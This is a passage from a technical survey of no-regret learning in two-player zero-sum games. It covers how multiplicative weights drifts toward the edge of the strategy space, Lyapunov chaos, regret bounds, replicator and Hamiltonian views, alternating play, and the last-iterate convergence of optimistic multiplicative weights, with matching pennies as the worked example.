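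Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and both players use step sizes below θ/7. Then at least two action probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often, and also climb back to θ/7 or more infinitely often.

The proof that they climb back uses regret. Let v be the value of the game to player 1, and suppose that one of player 1's actions stays below θ/7 from some round on. Shifting that probability onto player 1's other actions would change the payoffs by at most 2θ/7 per round, so player 1 is in effect playing a game without the action, worth at most v − θ. Player 2's regret is at most 2.1η per round in the long run, and low regret for player 2 means that player 1 cannot earn much more than this smaller game is worth. Player 1's average payoff is therefore at most v − θ + 2.1η + 2θ/7. But player 1 has low regret too. Against any average strategy of player 2, some action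 in the full game earns at least v, so player 1's average payoff is at least v − 2.1η. Both bounds can hold only if

θ ≤ 4.2η + 2θ/7.

If η is below θ/7, the right-hand side is less than 6.2θ/7, which is a contradiction. The early rounds don't matter, because a finite number of rounds does not affect a long-run average.

The other half of the theorem follows from the divergence result. In every late round some action is below the threshold, and there are finitely many actions, so at least one is below it infinitely often. That action also returns to θ/7 infinitely often, and in those rounds a different action must be below the threshold. Since there are finitely many actions, a second one must therefore also be below it infinitely often.

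The regret argument does not require an action's probability to have been close to zero, so it shows that no action of either player can have a probability that stays below θ/7 forever. Cheung left open whether every probability also comes arbitrarily close to zero or only some do, but in matching pennies all four do.

The condition on the step size is restrictive when an action is nearly redundant. If removing an action would reduce its owner's payoff by only 0.01, the theorem requires a step below 0.0014 and guarantees only that the action's probability returns to 0.0014. The running example narrowly fails the condition, since its step of 0.2 is more than 1/7, but the direct calculation shows the same pattern.

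### Near-pure play in larger games

Cheung's theorem leaves open how many actions have tiny probabilities at once. In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras proved that in most zero-sum games both players can end up playing nearly pure strategies at the same time. For any small δ, every region of the strategy space, however small, contains a starting point from which play reaches a state where each player plays a single action with probability at least 1 − δ. If no entry of the payoff matrix equals the value of the game, play also enters and leaves such states infinitely often. It has to leave because staying near one pair of pure strategies would keep the average payoff near one entry of the matrix, whereas low regret keeps it near the value.

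The result holds for some starting points in every region, though not necessarily most. It also requires very small steps. For matching pennies with δ = 0.01, the paper's formula allows steps up to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, but a step of 0.2 produces the same behaviour within a few hundred rounds, so the restriction seems to come from the method of proof. The theorem also excludes games where two entries in a row or column are equal, or where some two-by-two part of the matrix is trivial, meaning that each player's preference between the two actions does not depend on the opponent. Rock-paper-scissors fails the second requirement, and Cheung and Piliouras treat it separately.

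With more than two actions, play need not approach the corners in a fixed order either. Cheung and Piliouras cite Aguiar and Castro, who found "chaotic switching" in a two-person game, and Gaunersdorfer, who found more regular patterns in systems with fewer dimensions. Describing play in these larger games as "cycling" could therefore be misleading even about the order.

### Chaos in the space of accumulated payoffs

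The rule has no randomness, so the sequence of corners could be predicted from an exact starting point. But Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed how quickly small errors in the starting point can grow. They describe the state of play by m + n numbers, the accumulated payoff of each action multiplied by η, and track how the volume of a set of possible starting points changes from round to round.

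One round of MWU adds to each of a player's totals an amount that depends only on the opponent's totals. The matrix of partial derivatives of the update therefore has ones on its diagonal, and its only other non-zero entries link one player's totals to the other's. The determinant of this matrix is the factor by which a small volume grows, and for such a matrix it has the form 1 + Cη² plus terms of order η⁴ and smaller. In a zero-sum game, C is the variance of

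A(i, j) − (Aq)(i) − (Aᵀp)(j)

when player 1 draws i from p and player 2 draws j from q. A variance is never negative, and this one is positive for fully mixed strategies unless the whole game is trivial. As long as every probability in the set stays above some δ, and η is small enough, the volume grows by at least a fixed factor per round, and so exponentially.

In matching pennies we can work in the plane of a and b, where the factor is exact:

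1 + η²(1 − tanh² a)(1 − tanh² b) = 1 + η² exp(−2 KL).

At the equilibrium, with η = 0.2, areas grow by 4% per round and the distance between two nearby starting points doubles every 35 rounds. A rounding error in the sixteenth digit near the equilibrium grows to order 1 after about 1,900 rounds. This doubling time is called the Lyapunov time, and a system is Lyapunov chaotic if small errors keep growing exponentially. Cheung and Piliouras show that for MWU the Lyapunov time is at most of order 1/η². In matching pennies with η = 0.01, the Lyapunov time is about 14,000 rounds.

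They illustrate this with matching pennies, using payoffs of 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.1. A small square of starting points around the equilibrium rotates and spreads out like a tornado over 3,000 rounds. A square placed off-centre circles the equilibrium and stretches into a long, thin shape.

Each accumulated total, scaled by η, moves by at most η per round, so the volume of a set can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds. The exponential growth therefore cannot continue forever, and part of the set must eventually leave the region where every probability exceeds δ. This gives a different proof that play approaches the edge. It is weaker than the 2018 theorem because it covers only some starting points in every region, but it does not need an interior equilibrium, and it allows steps that shrink like 1/√t if they start large enough.

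Near the edge, the theorem no longer guarantees exponential growth. Cheung and Piliouras go further than the theorem when they write in their abstract that the range of possible states blows up exponentially "everywhere in the payoff space". In matching pennies, the factor 1 + η² exp(−2 KL) falls towards 1 as the KL distance grows, so fast that, for a small patch of starting points around (0.75, 0.5), all the factors over an endless match multiply to only about five. Nearby matches still drift apart, because the one further out takes longer over each stay and falls behind, but the separation grows roughly in proportion to the number of stays. In this game, unpredictability grows exponentially only early in the match, near the equilibrium.

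The 2020 paper also cautions that a set of states can cover a huge range of accumulated payoffs and still correspond to almost the same strategies. A player whose accumulated payoff for heads leads by 200 and one whose lead is 300 both show heads practically every time. The difference becomes visible only when one of them switches to tails sooner than the other.

Simulations near the edge have another numerical problem, unrelated to chaos. A program that stores only x and y in ordinary double precision rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1. After about 4,000 rounds of the running example, one of the two probabilities rounds to exactly 1. MWU never raises a probability from zero, so that player then shows heads forever and loses every round. The output might look as if play had converged. Storing a and b instead avoids the rounding problem.

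None of this affects the theorem about averages. Cheung and Piliouras use the weather to distinguish instability from unpredictability. Everyone knows the weather will change, but it is hard to say how. Long-run averages can be predictable even when the day-to-day state is not.

### What the edge does to regret

With a fixed step size η, the general regret bound levels off at order η, which is far too pessimistic for the running example. Cheung's lower bound, of order 1/(ηT), is much smaller for large T, and he asked whether better bounds were possible.

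Bailey and Piliouras showed that gradient descent's total regret in two-action games grows at most in proportion to √T. In the version they study, each player keeps a running total of every action's payoffs, multiplies the totals by a fixed step size η and plays the closest point of the simplex. The best previously known bound for a fixed step in this setting was proportional to T, which holds even for a player who never learns.

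Their proof that the rate cannot be improved uses matching pennies with η = 1, a step that would look reckless in a textbook. In this game the rule is simple. A player shows heads for certain if heads leads tails by 1 or more in that player's totals, shows tails for certain if it trails by 1 or more, and mixes only in between. Start both leads at 1. The leads then change by 2 in every round, so they are always odd and neither player ever mixes:

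(1, 1), (3, −1), (1, −3), (−1, −5), (−3, −3), (−5, −1), (−7, 1), …

Play spends one round at heads–heads, two at heads–tails, three at tails–tails, four at tails–heads, five at heads–heads again, and so on, with the k-th stay lasting k rounds. After 140 stays, or 9,870 rounds, the two players' regrets add up to exactly 140, or 0.014 per round. MWU with a step of 0.2 has almost the same regret per round.

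The example also shows why playing near the edge keeps regret low. A player who uses the action with the best record earns what that action earns, so regret stays constant while that action leads, even if the player is losing. Regret rises only in the round when the other action overtakes. It rises by 1, because the player loses 1 with the old action while the best total in hindsight does not change. The stays keep getting longer, so T rounds contain only about √(2T) such rounds. Players who kept mixing near the equilibrium would switch far more often. MWU spreads each switch over many rounds, but regret still rises by about 1 per switch.

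The low regret depends on both players using the rule, because a fixed large step leaves a player unprotected against a clever opponent. For example, against gradient descent with η = 1, an opponent who tracks the totals can always show the opposite of what the player is about to show. The player then loses every round, while always showing heads would have broken even, so regret grows by 1 per round.

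It is less clear how far the √T rate extends. The published version of the paper reports simulations in larger games, and Bailey and Piliouras write in its abstract that these suggest the bound holds for all zero-sum games. One NeurIPS referee called the simulated games "rather benign" and asked them to weaken the claim. Another pointed out that the proof tracks the exact path of play, which would be hard to write down with more actions. A player with two actions has only one lead to track, and the lead changes in a fixed order, but with three or more actions, several can compete for the lead at once, and the proof does not limit how often they overtake one another.

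When both players always play pure strategies, as in the example with η = 1, gradient descent is the same as fictitious play, an older rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past play. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) studies this connection in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and face the same payoffs.

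## Continuous time and alternating moves: play that circles the equilibrium

MWU raises the KL distance by order η² each round. Halving η cuts that increase to about a quarter and doubles the number of rounds in a lap around the equilibrium, so each lap adds about half as much. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears and play repeats the same loop forever. The drift also nearly disappears at ordinary step sizes if the players take turns instead of moving simultaneously.

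### The replicator equation

Measure time t as η times the number of rounds. For small η, exp(ηz) is close to 1 + ηz, so one round of MWU changes p(i) by η p(i) [(Aq)(i) − pᵀAq], plus terms of order η². Dividing by η and letting η go to zero gives

dp(i)/dt = p(i) [(Aq)(i) − pᵀAq],  dq(j)/dt = q(j) [pᵀAq − (Aᵀp)(j)].

This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which p(i) is the share of a population that belongs to type i. That share grows or shrinks according to how much better or worse the type does than the population average.

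The KL calculation becomes shorter in continuous time. Differentiating the distance and substituting the replicator equation leaves

dKL/dt = pᵀAq\* − p\*ᵀAq.

If the equilibrium is interior, both terms equal the value of the game, so the distance is constant. The two positive terms left over in the discrete proof are of order η² per round. A unit of time contains 1/η rounds, so they add only order η per unit of time and vanish as η goes to 0.

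For matching pennies the equations are da/dt = tanh b and db/dt = −tanh a. The KL distance stays at 0.1438, or equivalently, x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays at 3/64. Play therefore follows a closed loop through (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.75), the four points of the hand-made loop in the first section. A lap takes 6.74 units of time, or about 34 rounds at η = 0.2. The duality gap of the current strategies varies between 0.5 and 0.73. The gap of the average strategies at time t is (|a(t) − a(0)| + |b(t) − b(0)|)/t, which is at most 1.32/t because a and b stay on the loop.

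MWU with a small step follows this loop closely at first. At η = 0.01, a lap takes about 674 rounds and adds about 0.008 to the KL distance. At η = 0.001, a lap adds about 0.0008. Because the distance never stops growing, the replicator equation describes the early laps well but not the long run.

### Poincaré recurrence

When each player has two actions, the pair of strategies is a point in a plane, and a constant KL distance confines it to a closed curve. With three actions each, it takes four numbers to fix the two strategies, and the constant KL distance confines play only to a three-dimensional surface. Play there may never repeat exactly, but it keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. This property, called Poincaré recurrence, holds for all starting points except a set of zero volume.

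Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion is recurrent if it preserves volume and stays in a bounded region. The images of a small ball of starting points after one unit of time, two units, and so on all have the same volume, so a bounded region cannot hold an unlimited number of them without overlap. If the images after 5 and 12 units overlap, running time back by 5 units shows that the ball overlaps its own image after 7 units, so some points of the ball have returned to it.

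In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved recurrence for the continuous-time version of every FTRL rule in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. Each player keeps a running total y of every action's payoff and plays the strategy x that maximises ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x), where h is the regularizer. An entropy regularizer gives the replicator equation, and a squared-length regularizer gives a continuous form of gradient descent. The two players may use different regularizers.

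For the volume condition, the proof follows the differences between the payoff totals of a player's actions, because adding the same amount to every total leaves the strategy unchanged. The speed at which these differences change depends only on the opponent's strategy. A cloud of possible states can therefore shear and stretch, but its volume stays the same. For the boundedness condition, the proof uses the quantity

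G = Σ over players of [h\*(y) − ⟨y, x\*⟩], where h\*(y) = max over x of ⟨y, x⟩ − h(x)

and x\* is the player's equilibrium strategy. For the entropy penalty, G is the KL distance up to a constant. It stays constant by the same cancellation as before, and this keeps the payoff differences bounded.

Average regret falls quickly along these loops, even though the strategies never settle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* also proves that a continuous-time FTRL player's average regret is at most Ω/t, whatever the opponent does. For the entropy penalty and a uniform start, Ω is ln n for a player with n actions.

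If the game has no interior equilibrium, G falls until play has dropped the actions that no equilibrium uses. In the forfeit game, the inward pull weakens as the probability of forfeiting shrinks, and play ends up circling as in ordinary matching pennies. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that FTRL can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

Recurrence was known for the replicator equation before this general result, as *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) recounts. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends recurrence to harmonic games, another class of games in which players' interests conflict.

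### Learning as a mass on a spring

Hamilton's equations describe recurrent motion with a conserved quantity, such as that of a frictionless mass on a spring, which converts potential energy to kinetic energy and back while the total stays fixed. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* shows that these equations also describe continuous-time FTRL.

The translation treats player 1's accumulated strategy, the integral of x₁ over time, as the position, and player 1's accumulated payoffs as the momentum. Player 2's accumulated payoffs depend only on what player 1 has played so far, so position and momentum determine the state of both players. The kinetic energy is h\* evaluated at player 1's accumulated payoffs, and the potential energy is h\* evaluated at player 2's.

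In matching pennies the two energies are ln cosh a and ln cosh b, up to constants, so the total energy is the KL distance. Near the equilibrium their sum is close to a²/2 + b²/2, the energy of a unit mass on a unit spring. Such a mass completes a cycle in 2π ≈ 6.28 units of time. The running example takes 6.74 because ln cosh grows more slowly than a parabola, so on wider loops the pull back towards the centre is weaker than a spring's.

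Bailey and Piliouras think that using an equilibrium to predict how adaptive players behave is a mistake, like describing the Earth and the Moon by a single point at which they come to rest. They prove that, under continuous-time FTRL, play that starts away from an interior equilibrium always stays at least some fixed positive distance from it.

MWU is the forward Euler method for this system. It computes the velocity at the current state and holds it for a time η, which produces the tangent steps that raise the KL distance. Wibisono and colleagues compare it with the backward Euler method, in which each player responds to the strategy that the opponent is about to play. With the backward method, the energy falls, play converges to equilibrium and the average regret shrinks like 1/T. But each player's next strategy depends on the other's, so the two have to be solved for together. The optimistic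 rule of the next section replaces the unknown strategy with a forecast, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the energy falls under this rule too.

### Taking turns

Alternating play combines the two Euler methods. Player 1 responds to player 2's current strategy, and player 2 then responds to player 1's new one. No joint solving is needed, because player 1 has already moved. For matching pennies the rule is

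aʹ = a + η tanh b, bʹ = b − η tanh aʹ.

The only change from MWU is the prime on the last a. With the usual start and η = 0.2, one lap takes about 34 rounds:

| Round | x | y | KL distance | Gap of current strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.1438 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.323 | 0.1584 | 0.763 |
| 9 | 0.496 | 0.250 | 0.1434 | 0.507 |
| 13 | 0.321 | 0.328 | 0.1316 | 0.702 |
| 17 | 0.250 | 0.508 | 0.1446 | 0.517 |
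| 21 | 0.300 | 0.682 | 0.1585 | 0.765 |
| 26 | 0.512 | 0.749 | 0.1427 | 0.521 |
| 30 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.1316 | 0.701 |
| 34 | 0.751 | 0.484 | 0.1454 | 0.533 |

The KL distance rises and falls twice per lap and ends where it began. It differs slightly at round 34 because that round falls just past the end of the lap. Under simultaneous updates, the distance had nearly tripled by round 36.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Player 2 now responds to a position that differs from the old one by η tanh b, which changes the KL distance by about −η²(1 − tanh² a) tanh² b compared with simultaneous play. Adding this to the simultaneous rise of ½η²[(1 − tanh² a) tanh² b + (1 − tanh² b) tanh² a] leaves

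½η² (tanh² a − tanh² b).

The distance therefore rises while player 1's strategy is further from a fair coin than player 2's, and falls while player 2's is further. Each player's strategy is the further one for half of every lap, so the rises and falls cancel.

Alternating play also preserves areas in the plane of a and b. Player 1's move shifts a by an amount that depends only on b, and player 2's move shifts b by an amount that depends only on the new a. Each move slants a shape, like a stack of cards pushed sideways, without changing its area. Simultaneous MWU expands areas, and that expansion made early play unpredictable.

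Numerical schemes with this kind of structure are called symplectic integrators. Astronomers use them to compute planetary orbits over long periods because their energy errors stay small for a very long time. Alternating MWU corresponds to the simplest of them, the symplectic Euler method. Such schemes nearly conserve a slightly altered energy, which for matching pennies is, to first order in η,

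KL + (η/2) tanh a tanh b.

Over the whole lap in the table, this quantity stays within 0.0001 of its starting value.

Alternating moves also give the averages a smaller gap. If we pair each strategy of player 2 with player 1's reply to it, the gap has the same formula as under simultaneous play. After 34 rounds it is 0.005, compared with 0.060 after 36 rounds of simultaneous play. If a and b stay near this loop, the gap after T rounds is at most about 6.8/T. At 10,000 rounds this bound is 0.0007, while the gap under simultaneous play is 0.014.

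### From gradient steps to multiplicative weights

The clearest theorem on alternation concerns a simpler setting, in which strategies are arbitrary vectors instead of probabilities and the equilibrium is at zero. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, study players who take turns making gradient steps there. They prove that the quantity

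‖x₁‖²/η₁ + ‖x₂‖²/η₂ + ⟨x₁, Ax₂⟩

is exactly constant. If √(η₁η₂) is below 2/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, the strategies stay bounded. They also stay away from zero unless they start there. One round preserves volume, so Poincaré's theorem applies and play is recurrent, with steps that never have to shrink.

They also prove that an alternating gradient player has bounded regret against any opponent, for any fixed step η₁. Measured against a fixed strategy x, the regret is at most ‖x − x₁⁰‖²/η₁, where x₁⁰ is the player's first strategy. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because alternating play uses a different definition of regret, which counts each of the opponent's strategies twice, once against the player's old strategy and once against the reply. The player therefore gets credit for replies made after seeing the opponent's move, which ordinary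 regret doesn't allow.

Probabilities make the problem harder, because the energy is no longer quadratic and the altered energy is conserved only approximately. Wibisono and colleagues study alternating mirror descent, which includes alternating MWU, and bound the drift in the altered energy by a constant times η³ per round. With a step of order T^(−1/3), the two players' total regret is at most of order T^(1/3), and the gap of the averages is at most of order T^(−2/3). Each further decimal place takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under the classical guarantee. Their theorem assumes bounded distances between all pairs of strategies. KL distances are not bounded, but the regret formula involves only the distance from the starting point, which is at most ln n for a player who starts uniformly over n actions.

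Later work improves the rate by adding more correction terms to the energy. In *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent*, Katona, Wang and Wibisono (2024) obtained a total regret of order T^(1/5) and a gap of order T^(−4/5). They conjectured that the exponent of the regret could be made arbitrarily close to zero. The obstacle is that the full series of corrections need not converge, and the constants may grow quickly with each added term.

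Nan and Kroer (2026), in *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent*, overcame this by keeping about log₂ T terms for a match of T rounds and using a fixed step of order 1/log T. The error per round shrinks so fast with each added term that the total error over T rounds stays bounded. The regret is of order log T and the gap of the averages is of order (log T)/T for alternating MWU in every zero-sum matrix game, including games whose equilibria lie on the edge. They developed the proof with GPT-5.6 Sol and formalised it in the proof checker Lean with GPT-6 Astra.

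The constants are still enormous. In matching pennies with T = 10,000, the theorem's step is about 0.000005, at which the players would cover less than one per cent of a lap. The guaranteed gap drops below 2, the largest gap possible in this game, only after more than 21 million rounds. A step of 0.2 does far better in the running example, so the theorem establishes the rate but doesn't help in choosing a step.

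*Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) and *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) both give modified forms of MWU whose alternating regret is of order ln n however long the match lasts. But alternation does not help every rule. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) proves that the regret of alternating fictitious play can grow at least as fast as √T.

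### Circling is not converging

Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) proved in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* that when players take alternating gradient steps and project back onto the simplex, their average strategies have a gap of at most 15/(2ηT) in every matrix game, from every start. The largest step size η allowed depends on the game. In matching pennies it is about 0.088, which gives a bound of about 85/T.

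The same paper shows that the strategies themselves need not converge, using a game with two actions per player in which the gap of the last iterate stays away from zero however the step is tuned. Alternating MWU behaves the same way in the running example. The gap of the current strategies moves between about 0.5 and 0.77 over the lap and never falls below its starting value. Alternation stops the strategies from drifting outward but does not move them toward the equilibrium, so finding the equilibrium still requires averaging them.

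## Optimistic multiplicative weights: play that spirals inward

Averaging is easy when a strategy is a short list of probabilities, but hard when a neural network represents the strategy. A network's behaviour depends non-linearly on its weights, so a network built by averaging the weights of earlier networks need not play the average of their strategies. The players could store every past network and draw one at random each round, but that takes a lot of memory when the networks are large. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, treat averaging as unavailable for such networks.

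Researchers had in mind the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks play a zero-sum game: a generator produces fake images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2018), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proposed training GANs with an optimistic version of gradient descent. They pointed out that ordinary training amounts to two no-regret learners playing each other, and that even in well-behaved games only the average of their play is an equilibrium. In *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020), Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues note that the guarantee about averages relies on a convexity that GAN training lacks. The theorems in this section rely on the same convexity, so they do not cover GANs, even though GANs motivated them.

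### The rule and where it came from

Optimistic MWU (OMWU) differs from MWU in one place. The exponent contains twice the latest payoff minus the previous one:

pₜ₊₁(i) ∝ pₜ(i) · exp(η [2(Aqₜ)(i) − (Aqₜ₋₁)(i)]),
qₜ₊₁(j) ∝ qₜ(j) · exp(−η [2(Aᵀpₜ)(j) − (Aᵀpₜ₋₁)(j)]).

The sign ∝ stands for the usual rescaling. The bracket is a forecast of the next round's payoff, which assumes that the payoff will change by as much as it just did. When we add up the brackets over all rounds, the earlier payoffs cancel in pairs and leave the total payoff so far plus one extra copy of the latest payoff. OMWU is therefore MWU with the latest round counted twice, apart from a correction for the first round. The first round has no earlier payoff, so the players use the payoff from the starting strategies in its place and make an ordinary MWU step.

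L. D. Popov published the idea in 1980, before it had its current name. He used it with gradient steps to find saddle points, which generalise equilibria where one side minimises and the other maximises, and he proved that the current iterate converges. Few researchers in learning theory knew of this, and some of them later proved weaker results. In 2013 Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan studied learners who receive a guess of the next payoff and whose regret shrinks as the guesses improve. In 2015 Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire applied the idea to games, where the last payoff is a good guess because an opponent who learns in small steps changes slowly. When both players are optimistic, their average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, compared with 1/√T in the classical guarantee for MWU. Syrgkanis and colleagues also simulated OMWU, which they called "Optimistic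 Hedge". The players' strategies seemed to settle down, and the researchers asked whether they really converge.

### Why the forecast reverses the drift

The calculation that proved divergence for MWU also shows what the forecast does. Suppose that the equilibrium is interior, and write p̂ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ and q̂ = 2qₜ − qₜ₋₁ for the extrapolated strategies. Their entries sum to 1, so the payoffs against the equilibrium strategies cancel as before. With Z₁ and Z₂ again standing for the rescaling factors, the change in the KL distance is

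KLₜ₊₁ − KLₜ = [ln Z₁ − η pₜᵀAq̂] + [ln Z₂ + η p̂ᵀAqₜ] + η (pₜ₋₁ᵀAqₜ − pₜᵀAqₜ₋₁).

The two terms in square brackets are the outward push of MWU. For small η, they add up to about ½η²V, where V is the sum of the two players' payoff variances, each taken across that player's actions.

The last term is new. It contains the payoff player 1 would get if only player 2 had moved since the previous round, minus the payoff player 1 would get if only player 1 had moved. Each player shifts probability towards actions that do well, and a step of size η improves that player's payoff against a stationary opponent by about η times the variance of the payoffs. The difference is therefore about −ηV, and the whole term is about −η²V. This is twice the outward push and has the opposite sign, so the KL distance falls by about ½η²V per round under OMWU, which to leading order is the same rate at which it rises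 under MWU.

In the half log-odds of matching pennies, the rule is

aʹ = a + η(2 tanh b − tanh b₋), bʹ = b − η(2 tanh a − tanh a₋),

where the subscript minus marks the previous round's values. From the usual start of (0.75, 0.5) with η = 0.2, the KL distance goes from 0.1438 to 0.1488, then to 0.1444 and 0.1390. It rises in the first round because the players have no forecast yet and make the same move as under MWU. From the second round on it falls.

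| Round | x | y | KL distance | Gap of current strategies | Gap of averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.1438 | 0.500 | – |
| 9 | 0.462 | 0.278 | 0.1125 | 0.519 | 0.615 |
| 18 | 0.318 | 0.569 | 0.0803 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| 27 | 0.590 | 0.639 | 0.0566 | 0.458 | 0.118 |
| 36 | 0.596 | 0.399 | 0.0396 | 0.394 | 0.080 |

Play still circles the equilibrium because each player reacts to the other. The first lap takes about 32 rounds and moves play from (0.75, 0.5) to about (0.649, 0.500). The duality gap is slower to fall than the KL distance, and at round 18 it is still at its starting value.

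Close to the equilibrium, the KL distance shrinks by 4.2% per round and halves about every 16 rounds. After 1,000 rounds the gap of the current strategies is below 10⁻⁹. The averages now converge more slowly, because they always include the lopsided early rounds. Their gap tends to 3.25/T, which is 0.0032 after 1,000 rounds. In this match the current strategies approximate the equilibrium better than the averages from about round 200 onward.

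Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, play under OMWU spirals inward only if the step size η is below 1/√3, or about 0.577. Above that value, the forecast overshoots and nearby strategies move away from the equilibrium.

### The 2018 proof: descent, then contraction

Daskalakis and Panageas answered the question of Syrgkanis and colleagues for two-player zero-sum games. They proved that OMWU's strategies converge to the game's equilibrium if that equilibrium is unique, both players start from the uniform distribution and η is small enough. The proof has two phases.

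In the first phase, the KL distance falls by order η³ per round. The calculation above gives a fall of order η²V with an error of order η³, so the distance is certain to fall only while V is large enough to outweigh the error. A pair of strategies is α-close if every action either has probability at most α or earns within α of its player's average payoff. If a pair isn't α-close, some action has probability above α and a payoff that differs from the average by more than α, so it contributes more than α × α² = α³ to the variance V. If α is of order η^(1/3) with a large enough constant, this makes V at least of order η, and the fall of order η³ exceeds the error. The KL distance is at most ln(mn) at a uniform start and can't fall below zero, so play reaches an α-close pair within order ln(mn)/η³ rounds.

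A strategy pair can be α-close without being near equilibrium. For example, any pair of pure strategies is 0-close, since each player's only used action earns exactly the average. Daskalakis and Panageas rule out such pairs using the KL distance. This distance has not risen since the start, so no action that the equilibrium uses can have become very improbable. All those actions must therefore earn nearly the same, which makes the pair nearly an equilibrium of the smaller game that contains only them. Because the equilibrium is unique, the pair must be close to it, and it is closer when η is smaller.

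The second phase begins in this neighbourhood. OMWU needs the previous strategies as well as the current ones, so the proof treats both pairs together as a single state and studies how one round changes a small deviation from equilibrium. The answer lies in the eigenvalues of a matrix, the factors by which the round multiplies deviations in particular directions. For directions among the actions that the equilibrium uses, an eigenvalue λ satisfies

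|λ|² = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4σ²)),

where σ is proportional to η and depends on the game. This is below 1 for every small σ other than zero. In matching pennies σ equals η, and with η = 0.2 the larger value is 0.958, which gives the 4.2% fall per round. For an action that the equilibrium does not use, the factor is exp(−η × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much less than the value of the game the action earns. In the forfeit game this is exp(−0.2), or 0.82. When all the factors are below 1 the map is a contraction near the equilibrium, and play converges.

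Uniqueness matters in this phase because a direction with σ = 0 has a factor of exactly 1. Suppose that player 1 in matching pennies has two identical "heads" actions. Any split of the 50% probability of heads between them gives an equilibrium. Moving probability from one to the other changes nobody's payoff, so no learning rule of this kind contracts deviations in that direction. Daskalakis and Panageas defend the assumption by noting that games with several equilibria form a set of measure zero, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has a unique equilibrium with probability one. This argument does not apply to games that people design, which often have repeated or equivalent actions.

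The other conditions are also restrictive. A uniform start in matching pennies is already the equilibrium, so the theorem as stated is trivial for that game. A footnote extends it to other fully mixed starts, but the step size must then also depend on the start. Daskalakis and Panageas don't say how small η must be, but one of their lemmas requires η^(1/3) to be at most (mn)^(−1/s) for every probability s that the equilibrium gives to a used action. For matching pennies, this means a step size of at most 1/4096, at which the bound on the first phase is about 95 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. In a two-by-two game whose equilibrium uses some action 10% of the time, the step size would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸.

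The theorem is stated for a constant step size, but its proof may use a different one in each of the two phases. With the step size that brings play near the equilibrium, the contraction may not start at that distance. Players who don't know the equilibrium would have no direct way to tell when to switch.

### A fixed rate for each game

Wei and colleagues removed the tiny step and the switch. They proved that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the equilibrium is unique, the start is uniform and η is at most 1/8, then after t rounds the KL distance is at most

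C₃ (1 + C₄)⁻ᵗ.

Optimisation researchers call this a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. C₃ and C₄ are positive constants that depend on the game.

Their proof splits each round of OMWU into two moves, from a base strategy to the played strategy and from there to the next base. The players update the base with the payoffs they observe, and they play the base plus one more step in the direction of the latest payoff. Measuring both moves by KL divergence, Wei and colleagues show that the distance of the base strategy from equilibrium, plus a small correction, falls by at least 15/16 of the movement in that round. This corrected distance therefore keeps shrinking as long as the strategies are moving.

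It remains to show that play far from equilibrium moves. The first lower bound on the movement is only a constant times η² times the square of the KL distance. A quantity K that falls by cK² per round shrinks like 1/(ct), so this first stage gives a rate of 1/t. Once play is close enough to equilibrium, the movement is at least a constant times η² times the distance itself, which gives the linear rate.

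Daskalakis and Panageas had simulated random 50 by 50 games with η = 0.01 and guessed that the number of rounds needed to reach an error of ε grows like a power of 1/ε. Under a linear rate, it eventually grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε. Their simulations could still be consistent with a linear rate if the runs, which stopped at an error of about 0.008, ended before the linear stage began.

Wei and colleagues ran random 32 by 32 games for longer, and the logarithm of the KL distance did become a straight line. Larger steps gave steeper lines until OMWU diverged at a step of about 11. They had scaled the matrices to make individual payoffs small, so this corresponds to a step of roughly 1.7 when payoffs are spread between −1 and 1.

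The weakness of the result is that, for some games, C₃ and C₄ make the bound useless over any practical number of rounds. The next section describes a two-action game in which play really does converge slowly.

### Convergence without uniqueness

In June 2026, Orabona removed the uniqueness assumption in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. The theorem covers matrix games and any smooth function f(x, y) on two probability simplexes that is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. If L bounds how fast the gradient of f changes, OMWU converges to an equilibrium from every fully mixed start, with any constant step η below 1/(3L). In a matrix game with payoffs between −1 and 1, L is at most 1, so every step below 1/3 works, including the running example's 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 1/8 set by Wei and colleagues.

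The proof begins with Popov's argument from 1980, which uses the same bound of 1/(3L). The KL distance to any equilibrium, plus a small correction, never increases. The total movement over the whole match is finite, so the movement per round goes to zero. For gradient steps this nearly finishes the proof, because a gradient player slows down only near an equilibrium.

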